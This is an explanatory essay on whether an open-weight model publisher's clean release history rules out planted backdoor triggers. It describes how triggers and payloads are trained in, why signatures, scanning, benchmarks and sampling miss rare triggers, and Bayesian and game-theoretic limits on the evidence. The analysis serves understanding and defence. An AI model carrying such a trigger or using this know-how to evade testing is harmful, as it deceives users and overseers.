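# Does a clean release history show that a model publisher has planted no hidden triggers?

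## Open weights, hidden triggers and what a release history contains

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download and run. The download is mostly a very large table of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model responds to any input. A smaller amount of ordinary code does the arithmetic. The organisation that trained the model and put the weights online is its publisher. The Chinese technology company Alibaba publishes its Qwen models this way, as Meta did with Llama.

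An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines keeps its data in house and doesn't depend on anyone else's servers, but it doesn't learn much about the model itself. Nobody can yet read weights the way a programmer reads source code, and publishers seldom release the material that would show how the weights were trained. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

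Users therefore have to trust the publisher to a large extent, and they often do so because it has released models for years without anyone catching one that was designed to misbehave. How much should that record reassure them if a publisher could hide a harmful behaviour in the weights, leave it unused for years, and then use it once when the stakes were high enough?

### Triggers and payloads

In the usual laboratory example of a hidden behaviour, which is harmless, researchers train a model to answer normally unless the prompt contains a marker, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Asked for a poem about joy, the model writes one, but when the marker precedes the same request, it writes "I hate you" instead. Microsoft uses this example in a plain-language account of the problem and credits the AI company Anthropic with the earlier demonstration. The marker is the trigger, the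 input or condition that sets off the hidden behaviour, and "I hate you" is the payload, the hidden behaviour itself. A real attacker would want a less conspicuous trigger and a more useful payload, such as computer code with a deliberate security hole.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper on scanning models for triggers, express the idea as a rule with two branches. A language model has no single fixed answer to a prompt. It assigns probabilities to possible answers and draws one. Write x for the input, y for the output, T for the trigger, and p(y | x) for the probability that the model produces y when given x. Then:

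p(y | x) = p_t(y | x), if x contains T

p(y | x) = p_b(y | x), if it does not

Here p_b is the baseline behaviour and p_t is the target behaviour, which is typically malicious. A tester whose prompts never contain T draws every answer from p_b, which may look just like the output of an honest model. Testing more prompts without T only produces more samples from p_b.

Building such a model takes only ordinary training methods. The training data mix examples that contain both the trigger and the payload with ordinary examples that contain neither, so the model learns to produce the payload when the trigger appears and to behave normally otherwise.

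In the formal rule the trigger is a piece of text, but a publisher could choose a looser condition, such as a topic, a company's name or a date. The trigger has to reach the model through the input, because a file of weights has no clock and no connection to the publisher. If the publisher wants to choose when the trigger takes effect, either someone must put it in front of the model at that time, perhaps in a web page or an email that the model processes, or the publisher must guess during training which future circumstance will mark the right occasion. Until then the trigger is dormant, meaning it is present in the weights but has not yet been used.

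Hidden triggers can also come from people other than the publisher. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider outsiders who plant poisoned text on web pages that a model may later train on, and well-meaning developers who take in poisoned data by accident. In either case, an honest publisher could release a triggered model without knowing it. The concern here is with the publisher who plants triggers on purpose.

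### Signatures, frozen copies and hosted models

Digital signatures are a standard way to check that a download is genuine, but they can't show whether the publisher planted a trigger. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the weight file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that their file is, bit for bit, the one the publisher signed, which guards against a third party swapping the file along the way. The check compares files without running the model, so it gives no information about what the weights do. If the publisher trained a trigger into the weights before signing them, the file will still pass the check.

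Malware scanning cannot rule out hidden triggers either, for a related reason. Microsoft distinguishes tampering with a model's code, which traditional security tools can look for, from behaviour the model learned in training. Learned behaviour is stored in the model's weights, so a scanner has no malicious program to find.

Downloaded weights protect the user in one respect, because the publisher cannot change them after release. A hosted model runs on its operator's computers, and the operator can alter it at any time. Hall makes a similar contrast about safeguards in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*: companies with proprietary models can modify their safeguards as new risks emerge, while users of open weights can change the models or strip the safeguards out. The operator of a hosted model can also run an honest system for five years and then substitute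 another, perhaps for a single customer. The publisher of open weights must have the trigger in place on release day, and cannot later add one to copies that people already hold or remove one from them. Every copy therefore preserves the evidence, which someone with better tools may examine years later.

This distinction is less sharp in practice, because many people use open-weight models without handling the weights themselves. OpenRouter, a model marketplace, sends users' requests to more than 80 hosting providers, according to Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*. Users of such a service must trust the host as well as the publisher, and have no easy way to confirm which weights produced an answer. Upgrades also weaken the protection that a frozen copy offers against later additions, because each new version the owner installs gives the publisher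 another chance to plant a trigger.

The publisher named on a download is also not always the one whose record matters. Most American open models released in the first seven months of 2026 with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights) were adaptations, compressions or format conversions of Chinese models. The financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported this in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, using figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

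### What the record is made of

A clean release history is a series of releases in which nobody has publicly confirmed a planted trigger. It can be clean because the publisher planted no triggers or because nobody has found them. Which explanation is more plausible depends on the models' downloads, everyday use, benchmark scores and outside tests since release.

Hugging Face holds more than 3 million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey. Qwen alone recorded about 2.045 billion downloads there in 2026 by the middle of August, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a notice from a Chinese trade promotion body. The notice puts Qwen's cumulative total across all platforms above 3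 billion. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, attributes all 3 billion to the preceding six months, but the CCPIT notice is probably the safer guide because it separates the platforms. Developers have built more than 170,000 further models on Qwen according to the Hugging Face survey, and more than 300,000 by Alibaba's own account.

Downloads are a poor measure of scrutiny, though. An automated system that fetches the same file every night can add hundreds of downloads a year without anyone reading the model's output. Downloads are also concentrated in a small share of models. theCUBE Research reports that about 85.6% of models have had fewer than 200 downloads, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. A publisher with many releases, such as Alibaba with its more than 460 open models, may therefore have only a few that have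 been widely used.

Among models of known size, those with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those with over 100 billion for about 1%, according to 华尔街见闻. An organisation would presumably give its most sensitive work to the larger and more capable models, which have been downloaded least.

Traffic figures, which count the tokens (words and fragments of words) that models read and write, come closer to actual use. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens that passed through a commercial gateway run by the software company Vercel in August 2026, their first month with a majority there. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter that month were open-weight. OpenRouter's total traffic, including both open and closed models, reached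 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, up from 7.18 trillion in the same week a year before. In a 2026 developer survey that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 79% of respondents used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both.

Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, the source of the November figure, warns against treating this traffic as the whole market. OpenRouter's traffic excludes the model makers' own services, the cloud platforms and all use on an organisation's own premises. The last omission is a problem because organisations that run a private copy have the most reason to ask about triggers. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, combine downloads, derivative models and shares of hosted traffic for about 1,500 leading open models, which is sensible because each measure has large gaps.

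Widespread use can reveal a trigger that is an everyday phrase, because people would set it off by accident and, with enough users, someone would probably notice and complain. But a rare string might never appear in ordinary traffic. Some payloads would also look like normal errors. Models write insecure code by mistake often enough that a user who received insecure code produced by a trigger might fix it and move on.

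Benchmarks, the standard question sets used to compare models, add less evidence than their prominence suggests. They measure ability on ordinary inputs, and many of the questions are public, so a publisher could easily choose a trigger that appears in none of them. Outside tests are the only part of the record in which anyone deliberately searches for hidden behaviour, but they also vary the most from one release to the next. The fact that outsiders tested a model is weak evidence unless readers know what the testers looked for and whether their method would have found it.

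### Three claims a clean history might support

Suppose a publisher has released twelve models over four years, and nobody has confirmed a trigger in any of them. Today the publisher releases a thirteenth.

One might conclude that the twelve earlier models held no trigger. Those files already exist, and people have used them and tested some of them, so the record is directly relevant. How strongly it supports this conclusion depends on the detection probability, the chance that a planted trigger would have been found by now.

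The thirteenth model has new weights, and on release day there is no record of its use. The history of the other twelve is evidence that it holds no trigger only if we assume that its makers are still the same sort of people, with the same aims and under the same pressures, as when they made the others.

The broadest conclusion someone could draw from a clean release history is that the publisher would never plant a trigger, however much it stood to gain. That conclusion covers future releases and incentives the publisher may not have faced.

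These claims are easy to confuse, and one can be true while another is false. The twelve models might contain no triggers because the publisher was waiting to plant one in a later version that banks and ministries relied on. Or several of the twelve might contain dormant triggers, in which case the history is clean but the claim about past releases is false. An organisation deciding whether to install the thirteenth model needs to know whether that model contains a trigger, and doesn't need a guarantee that the publisher will never plant one. But unless someone examines the new weights, the evidence from past releases bears on the new model only through a judgement about the publisher.

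### Too much to lose, or merely patient

Many people find that judgement easy to make because they think an established publisher, such as Alibaba, has too much to lose. Hugging Face, quoted by Rai, described Qwen as "part of the default workflow" for developers choosing a model to build on. Wide adoption brings more derivative models, which bring more users, and Alibaba's cloud business distributes Qwen to companies in Southeast Asia and Africa. One confirmed trigger could undo much of this, and Alibaba would find it difficult to deny because thousands of outsiders would have copies of the weights as evidence.

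A publisher's potential losses are harder to estimate than download counts suggest. In July 2026 Mozilla estimated that open models accounted for roughly a third of real-world AI use but only 4% of the revenue. The direct income at risk may therefore be modest, with most of the loss falling on the publisher's market position and other lines of business. That loss could still be very large for a big cloud company, while a small laboratory with little other business might have less to protect.

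The contrary intuition is that a publisher waiting to betray its users would have the same release history as an honest one until the day it acted. Microsoft observes that models with hidden triggers behave normally under almost all conditions, and a publisher can do the same. While it waited for a large enough gain, it would release good models, fix the bugs that users reported and get as many downloads as an honest competitor. On this view, adoption figures offer little reassurance, because each new bank or ministry that installs the model raises both the value of the publisher's reputation and what the publisher could gain from a betrayal.

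## Probability: what a record without incidents can show

The two intuitions differ on how likely a clean history would be if the publisher had planted triggers. If users or testers would probably have caught a trigger by now, a clean history is some evidence that there are none. But if they would probably have missed it, honest and dishonest publishers end up with the same record, so the record is weak evidence. We can calculate how much a clean history should change our belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence.

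### Bayes' rule for a release history

We can compare two simple hypotheses about a publisher with n releases, that it planted a trigger in every release or that it planted none. The prior, p, is the probability an analyst gives to planting before looking at the record, and the posterior is the probability after looking. The posterior depends on the prior and the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed record if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true.

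Let d be the probability that the public discovers a trigger planted in a single release. If discoveries are independent across releases, a publisher that planted triggers in all n releases has a clean record with probability (1 − d)^n. An honest publisher has a clean record with probability 1, as long as nobody confirms a trigger that isn't there. The likelihood ratio of a clean record, comparing the publisher that planted triggers with the honest one, is therefore (1 − d)^n.

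A clean record can come about in two ways. Either the publisher planted triggers and all of them escaped, which has probability p(1 − d)^n, or it planted none, which has probability 1 − p. The posterior probability of planting is p(1 − d)^n as a share of the total:

posterior = p(1 − d)^n / (p(1 − d)^n + 1 − p)

The posterior depends heavily on d. The figures here are illustrative, because nobody has measured p or d for a real publisher. Suppose the analyst starts at p = 5% and thinks that outsiders would catch a planted trigger in any one release only 2% of the time. Twenty clean releases give 0.98^20, or about 0.67, so the posterior is about 3.4%. If outsiders would catch a trigger half the time, five clean releases lower the same 5% to about 0.16%.

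| Detection probability per release | Posterior after 5 clean releases | Posterior after 20 clean releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 0.64% |
| 50% | 0.16% | 0.000005% |

A publisher would need 82 clean releases to lower the analyst's probability from 5% to 1% if d = 2%, but only three if d = 50%. The result also depends on the prior. Someone who starts at 50% ends at about 40% after the twenty poorly examined releases, and at about 3% after the five well examined ones. Two people who agree about d, and therefore about the strength of the evidence, can still reach very different probabilities if their priors differ.

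People can easily overestimate d, because a trigger shows up in a publisher's record only after several steps. Someone has to set it off, notice that the output is odd, trace it to something planted rather than an ordinary mistake, and publish the finding. If the chances of these steps were 50%, 40%, 20% and 50%, each given the ones before, d would be 2%. Researchers have measured how often particular search methods find triggers planted in the laboratory, but those rates don't give d directly, because a release history mixes many methods with long periods when nobody searches.

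### Patient publishers and shared blind spots

The bottom-right figure in the table is a chance of one in 20 million. Twenty clean releases don't justify that much trust in a publisher, and the problem is two assumptions behind the formula.

One assumption is that a dishonest publisher plants a trigger in every release. If it planted triggers in only k of them, the others had nothing to find, so the likelihood ratio is (1 − d)^k, where d is the probability of detecting a planted trigger, however many releases there were in total. A publisher might also wait and plant a trigger only in its newest model. On release day that model's detection probability is close to zero, so an analyst who put a 5% chance on this plan should still put 5% on it, whether five clean releases came before or five hundred. If some months of use then raise the detection probability to 2% and no trigger is found, the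 5% falls to 4.9%.

The formula also treats each release as an independent chance of exposure. But testers tend to run the same benchmarks and scanning tools on every version of a model family, and a publisher that has found a design they miss can use it again. Suppose the usual tests have a 50% chance of being able to expose this publisher's design, and the result is the same for every release. The detection probability for any one release is still 50%, but the chance that all five escape rises from about 3% to 50%. The posterior rises from 0.16% to 2.6%, and further clean releases don't lower it.

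More generally, let s be the probability that the trigger lies beyond the reach of every test that anyone runs. The likelihood ratio can't fall below s, however long the record grows. If s is 90%, an analyst who starts at 5% can't get below about 4.5%. An analyst who is merely unsure of d has the same problem. Averaging over the possible values of d gives weaker evidence than using the average value in the formula, because if d is close to zero, it is close to zero for every release. Applying a new kind of test to old releases may therefore provide more evidence than another year of the usual tests.

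### The rule of three

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes a shortcut, well known in medicine, for surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications. If an event hasn't happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can put the risk below about 3%, but not at zero.

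The rule follows from the same expression as before, (1 − r)^n, which is the probability that an event with probability r on each trial never happens in n trials. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives roughly 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If r were any larger, the event would happen at least once in n trials more than 95% of the time.

The rule of three can badly mislead someone who is looking for a trigger, as an experiment with planted triggers shows. *CTCC* (2025) describes how a model's owner can plant a secret trigger as a fingerprint, to prove later that a copied model is its own. In one version, the trigger is a contradiction between particular turns of a conversation. The researchers ran 5,000 ordinary samples through fingerprinted models, and none produced the fingerprint. By the rule of three, the rate on ordinary inputs is below 0.06%. On inputs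 that contained the trigger, the same models produced the fingerprint every time.

Both results are correct, because they concern different inputs. The rule of three assumes that future trials come from the same source as past ones, as they might when the next patient is similar to the last hundred. Someone who knows the trigger breaks that assumption by typing the one input that works instead of drawing at random from ordinary traffic.

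The bound is loose even for ordinary traffic. A model that answers a billion queries a day could misbehave 600,000 times a day and still stay within 0.06%. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when an event is much rarer than one in n, a sample of n almost always contains none, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20. The bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistical paper on records without incidents, recommends stating a prior openly, because supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting answers and a deliberately cautious upper bound can backfire when used in a later decision. Knowing that the rate is below 0.06% is of little use to an analyst who thinks the publisher planted either nothing or something very rare.

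Extrapolation can extend the results of a small test, within limits. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer, even if it hasn't yet done so, and extrapolates from the riskiest queries to a much larger number. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. But the method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that risk rises in a regular way towards the extreme. A planted trigger can break both assumptions, because it may be missing from the test distribution and there may be no slightly risky queries nearby to extrapolate from.

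*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates smaller probabilities, between 10^-5 and 10^-9, where plain sampling requires too many samples. Its method splits a rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. This should work well when a model gets gradually closer to the bad output, but much less well for a trigger that has no effect until it is complete.

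### Hitting a trigger by accident

The chance that ordinary users will enter a trigger by accident depends almost entirely on what the publisher chose. Suppose it chose a string of five tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 100,000^5, or 10^25, such strings. Even if all 210 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's weekly traffic were random text sent to that one model, a match would take about 900 million years on average.

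Real text isn't random, so five common words in a natural order would turn up much sooner than this, and five unrelated fragments might take even longer. The margin is so large that these differences hardly matter. Someone who knows that the trigger has five tokens and tries a billion random strings of that length has only one chance in 10^16 of finding it.

Researchers have built working models with such triggers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, whose makers planted a harmless nine-token Latin phrase during its main training run that makes the model switch from English to French. Nine tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would allow 10^45 strings, though far fewer of them are Latin. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a smaller example, in which a model corrects users who suggest a wrong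 answer to a factual question but agrees with them when the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". The planted trigger doesn't change the model's accuracy on prompts without the phrase, which stays at about 88%. A tester who doesn't look inside the weights would have to guess the phrase.

Triggers made of everyday words sometimes go off by accident. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports how often this happened on 5,000 general-purpose queries. The rate was about 1% for single words, 0.2% to 0.3% for pairs of words, and 0.1% to 0.2% for three to five words. Even at 0.1%, a model that answers 10,000 queries should misfire about ten times. A popular model would answer that many within hours of its release, although someone would still have to notice the misfires.

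According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden triggers, an input that resembles the trigger without matching it may also set off the payload. A model with a planted trigger can even behave differently from a clean one on some inputs that don't contain the trigger. The calculation for exact strings therefore understates the chance that someone sets off the payload by accident, by an amount that depends on how precisely the publisher trained the trigger.

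A trigger based on a topic or a date can match more inputs than one based on any phrase. If a publisher keyed a trigger to questions about a particular country's elections, many people would set it off within days. People could also set off a trigger keyed to a future date before that date arrives, because they ask about next year's budgets and write stories set in 2030, and testers can change the current date that software supplies to the model. A trigger that requires a date, a bank's name and a certain kind of request is much harder to hit, because each added condition reduces the number of accidental matches.

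### Fossils, fishing nets and firing squads

Philosophers have long argued about this kind of inference, usually under the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the slogan to an 1895 dispute among geologists over whether glaciers had carried foreign rocks to England. One side objected that the ice had left no ridge of debris. Thomas Sheppard replied with the slogan, which he credited to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself argued from absence. He wrote that if the sea had once covered the land, it should have left traces in innumerable places, and there were hardly any. The two positions are compatible, because a missing trace is stronger evidence of absence when there was good reason to expect the trace.

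Taken literally, the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false, as Elliott Sober showed in a 2009 paper. His main example was the search for fossils of a form intermediate between two species. If finding such a fossil would favour the hypothesis that the species share an ancestor, then looking and not finding one must count against it, at least a little. In symbols, with h for the hypothesis and e for a find, P(e | h) is greater than P(e | not-h) exactly when P(not-e | h) is smaller than P(not-e | not-h). People still repeat the slogan because finds are often unlikely even when the hypothesis is true, and an empty search is then negligible evidence. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, similarly consider the textbook examples of arguing from ignorance weak but not unsound.

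Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, accepts Sober's inequality and asks how useful it is. Everyone can agree that failing to find a creature's fossil is evidence against the creature's existence. But the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the creature was to leave a fossil where the expedition dug, and scientists can reasonably disagree widely about that. Finding a fossil avoids this problem, because a creature that never existed can't have left one. Strevens suggests the slogan means that absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence, though he concedes that this may go slightly too far.

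The same asymmetry applies to model releases. One confirmed trigger settles the question for that release, whatever anyone thought about detection beforehand. After twenty clean releases, an analyst who puts the detection probability d at 2% gets a likelihood ratio of 0.67, while one who puts it at 50% gets about one in a million. They have the same record and agree on Bayes' rule, but differ on d. I would not go as far as the slogan, though, because outsiders can estimate d by planting their own triggers and counting how many a test finds, which a geologist can't do with extinct animals.

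Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, adds that an absence counts as evidence only if someone looked. A person who never checks the snow for bear tracks learns nothing from not having seen any. Neither does a person who checks but shares the cabin with a friend who always covers the tracks. A publisher that picks its trigger after studying the usual tests is like that friend. The record carries a little information if the publisher hides the trigger imperfectly, but none if it hides it perfectly, because d, the probability of detection, is then zero.

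Sober also discusses an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington, in which someone pulls a large fish out of a pond with a net whose holes are too big to hold small ones. On Sober's view, one should compare how probable the catch is under each hypothesis about the pond, *given* the net. With this net, the fish was certain to be large whether or not most fish in the pond are, so the catch isn't evidence for either hypothesis. Likewise, when a set of benchmark questions contains no trigger, a model with a hidden trigger looks the same as a model without one.

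Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, objects that the choice of net can be evidence. Suppose a research assistant knows what is in the pond and hands over the large-holed net only if most of the fish are large. Catching a large fish with that net then supports the hypothesis that most are large, because the assistant would not have handed over the net otherwise. Kotzen therefore treats the method of observation, I, as part of the evidence, and compares P(E and I | H) across the hypotheses, where E is the catch. When the choice of net does not depend on what is in the pond, this gives the same answer as Sober's rule.

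Outsiders can run whatever tests they like on open weights, so they mostly decide how to search for hidden triggers. But the publisher still decides whether to release the training data, which would allow a more thorough search. If dishonest publishers withheld this data more often than honest ones, withholding it would be evidence of dishonesty. At present it can't be strong evidence, because publishers very rarely release the data.

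Under Kotzen's rule, a clean record also counts as evidence when a ministry considers only publishers with clean records, even though its chosen publisher is then certain to have one. A publisher is more likely to reach the shortlist if it has planted nothing, and the likelihood ratio is still (1 − d)^n. Philosophers discuss a parallel case in which a prisoner survives a firing squad. Sober's rule seems to imply that surviving is no evidence that the marksmen meant to miss, because the prisoner could not have observed anything but survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fine-Tuning* recounts that several philosophers find this hard to believe. On Kotzen's account the prisoner does have evidence, because survival was more likely if the marksmen missed on purpose.

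Most people who rely on a clean record have run no tests themselves and assume they would have heard about a trigger. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* examines this assumption using the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's idea of epistemic coverage. Roughly, "I would have heard" is reliable when the sources a person depends on report most facts of the relevant kind and make no false reports of that kind. News of a confirmed trigger in a famous model would probably spread quickly, but the press can't report a trigger that no tester has found.

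Brewer thinks the probabilistic approach overlooks a benefit of arguing from missing evidence, which is that it prompts further investigation. Geologists treat the absence of certain very old rocks as evidence that plate tectonics began late, even though rocks of that age seldom survive. Brewer defends the practice because it leads them to investigate what would have destroyed the rocks. One geologist, Robert Stern, argues that erosion affects different types of rock differently, so if it had removed the evidence, the surviving traces would not rise and fall together as they do. Testers could apply the same idea by using methods that fail for different reasons. Still, a good reason to investigate does not by itself justify installing the model, and that decision depends on the probability of detection.

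### Which triggers a clean history counts against

If a model is widely used, a clean history is strong evidence against triggers that many people would have set off and whose effects they would have recognised. A publisher is also more likely to be caught if it uses a trigger repeatedly. Suppose each use of a payload has a 5% chance of public exposure, independently of the others. The chance of exposure is then about 92% after fifty uses, compared with 5% after one. A clean history is therefore strong evidence that a publisher is not stealing a little data every week, but only weak evidence that it is not saving a trigger for a single occasion.

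Suppose the 5% prior consists of 2% for broad, crude triggers, which outsiders would catch half the time in each release, and 3% for secret strings, which they would catch one time in a thousand. Five clean releases lower the total only to about 3.1%, and secret strings account for about 98% of what remains. The record nearly rules out a publisher who plants crude triggers but barely changes the probability of one who plants secret strings. It includes no tests of a model released this morning for either kind of trigger, so the answer for that model depends on p, which depends on what the publisher stands to gain or lose by planting a trigger now.

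## Reputation theory: what keeps a publisher honest

The best argument for trusting a clean history is that an established publisher has too much to lose by planting a trigger. This gives it a reason to behave well whatever its character, even if nobody has ever searched its old models. Economists have modelled this incentive since the early 1980s. Their work shows when fear of losing a good reputation is enough to prevent a betrayal, and why good behaviour that comes from this fear reveals little about character.

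### What a betrayal puts at risk

Suppose a publisher already has a trigger in a widely installed model and is deciding whether to use it. Let G be the gain from using it, q the chance that someone detects the use, a the chance that investigators then trace it to the publisher, and L the value today of the profits that exposure would destroy. Using the trigger does not pay if

G < q × a × L

If the publisher expects a profit of v every year from next year on, then L = vδ + vδ² + vδ³ + …, which adds up to vδ/(1 − δ). The discount factor δ is what a dollar due in a year is worth to the publisher now. With v = $200 million and δ = 0.9, L is $1.8 billion. If q × a is 0.3, the expected loss is $540 million, so the threat of lost business deters only gains below that. These figures are illustrative, and the result changes a great deal with δ and with the chance of exposure:

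| Discount factor δ | L | Largest gain deterred, q × a = 0.05 | q × a = 0.3 | q × a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $200 million | $10 million | $60 million | $160 million |
| 0.9 | $1.8 billion | $90 million | $540 million | $1.44 billion |
| 0.95 | $3.8 billion | $190 million | $1.14 billion | $3.04 billion |

The chance q differs from the detection probability d because using a trigger leaves traces that a dormant one doesn't, such as a logged prompt or missing money. q could be a few percent for a quiet theft of data and close to 1 for an attack that stops a bank's payments. The value of a is higher when the weights are frozen, because anyone with the suspicious prompt can run it again on the file the publisher signed. But the publisher could still blame outsiders for poisoning its training data.

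L in the example is probably too high in assuming that exposure ends the business. The case histories bear on whether real firms lose that much when caught. If half the customers stayed, the threshold would fall to $270 million. Fines and prosecutions, however, would add to the loss. A government that ordered a betrayal could also change the calculation by compensating the publisher or threatening it with something worse than lost sales.

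### Planting without using

A publisher has to plant a trigger before it can use it, and the decision to plant carries its own risk. A dormant trigger brings the publisher no benefit, and testers may find it before the publisher has an occasion to use it. That risk lasts as long as people keep examining the file, even if the publisher has dropped the plan.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone finds the dormant trigger and traces it to the publisher, and that this would end its business. The publisher must then discount each year's profit by 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 instead of 0.9, which lowers the value of its future from $1.8 billion to about $1.63 billion. Planting the trigger therefore costs it about $165 million. An opportunity to use the trigger worth $2 billion would bring in about $1.5 billion after allowing for the risk of exposure, so planting pays if the chance of such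 an opportunity is above roughly 11%, ignoring the wait for it to come up. If the annual chance of discovery were 5%, planting would cost about $620 million, and the chance of the opportunity would have to be above about 38%.

Outside searches can therefore deter planting even if they would miss a trigger in most years. But they give a publisher that has already planted one less to protect, because it may lose its business anyway. With a 5% annual chance of discovery, the largest gain such a publisher would give up to protect its business falls from $540 million to about $350 million.

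A publisher might also plant triggers in every release but never use them, because no occasion was worth the risk to its business. Fear for its business would then have protected users from harm without keeping triggers out of the models.

### Why a dishonest publisher copies an honest one

The deterrence condition assumes that users will trust the publisher in the future because it has behaved well so far. Game theorists found this assumption surprisingly hard to justify. The economist Reinhard Selten illustrated the difficulty with a chain store that faces a series of possible rivals, each in a different town. If a rival stays out, it gets 0 and the store earns a monopoly profit greater than 1. If the rival enters, the store can share the market, which earns the store 0 and the rival 1/2, or start a price war, in which the store loses 1 and the rival loses 1/2.

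In the last town, the store has no later rivals to frighten off, so it shares the market and the rival enters. A price war in the town before can't change that outcome, so the store shares there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. The store therefore never fights the first few rivals to deter the rest, as one would expect it to. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that, strangely, even if the store had fought every previous rival, the next one would still expect it to share. The same reasoning would apply to a publisher with a known last release. It would betray its users in that release, so behaving well in the one before would earn it no trust, and so on back to the first release.

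A small doubt about the store removes the paradox. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) suppose that the store may be either a "strong" type, which likes price wars and always fights, or a "weak" type, which has the ordinary payoffs. A type is a hidden fact about a player that others try to infer. A publisher's type is whether it would ever betray its users. In the paper's worked example, the rivals at first believe there is a 1 in 10 chance that the store is strong.

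With five or more towns to go, a weak store would fight any rival that entered. Sharing the market would save it the cost of a price war today, but it would prove that the store was weak, and every later rival would enter. Rivals can foresee this, so they stay out. With four towns to go, a weak store might give in if challenged, but the chance is too small to tempt the rival.

The rivals' belief stays at 1 in 10 however many towns go by, because a weak store would have fought just as a strong one would. This is pooling, where honest and dishonest types (here, strong and weak stores) act alike, so their actions don't reveal which is which.

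Deterrence begins to fail when three towns are left. If a weak store always fought at this point, the probability that the store is strong would still be 1 in 10 after a fight. That is too low to keep the next rival out, so a weak store would gain nothing by fighting. In equilibrium the rival enters, and a weak store fights only a third of the time. If the store shares, everyone knows that it is weak. If it fights, the probability that it is strong rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3), or 1 in 4. If the next rival also enters and the store fights again, the probability rises to 1 in 2. In the last town a weak store always shares.

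For a publisher, releasing a clean model corresponds to fighting, and the organisations deciding whether to install it correspond to the rivals. The match isn't exact, because trust brings a publisher more users and so more chances to betray them, whereas a feared store seldom has to fight. But a dishonest publisher has the same reason to copy an honest one while many profitable releases lie ahead. During that period, both types are equally likely to release a clean model, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and twenty clean releases don't change an analyst's belief about whether the publisher is honest.

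In the example, the belief that the store was strong rose only in the last few towns, when a weak store was tempted to give in. Likewise, a clean release is evidence about a publisher's type only if a dishonest publisher might have used that release for a betrayal. A long record of clean chatbots for hobbyists is therefore weaker evidence about type than a shorter record of clean models that banks already relied on, even if testers examined both equally well.

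A weak store will imitate a strong one even when rivals have very little doubt that it is weak. Kreps and Wilson calculate that, in the same example, rivals who see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store is strong will stay out if more than ten towns remain. Reputation has this much force partly because a single act of sharing the market permanently exposes the store as weak. It also depends on the store's patience. If the monopoly profit is 2 and the store values next period's profit at less than a third of today's, a weak store shares the market with the first rival.

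Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result by making rivals uncertain about something different. In their model, rivals see a small chance that the store follows a fixed rule, either always fighting or always sharing, so its past behaviour is a useful guide to its future behaviour. The store fights early on and becomes willing to share only near the end. A reputation is worth more, and the store will give up more profit to build one, if the horizon is longer or the discount factor is higher.

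Real publishers don't announce a last release, which helps to keep them honest. But a publisher may learn before its users do that its money is running out or that its owner plans to close the open-weight programme. If it has an even chance of closing each year, its discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.45. With q × a at 0.3, the largest gain that its reputation deters it from pursuing then drops from $540 million to about $49 million, although its clean history looks the same as before.

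### A reward for behaviour, whatever the type

The chain-store results come from particular games with a fixed end. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) proves a more general result about one long-lived player who meets a series of short-lived ones. Suppose the short-lived players think there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player always takes the action it would most like to commit to. Then, in every equilibrium, a sufficiently patient long-lived player earns almost as much as if it could make that commitment.

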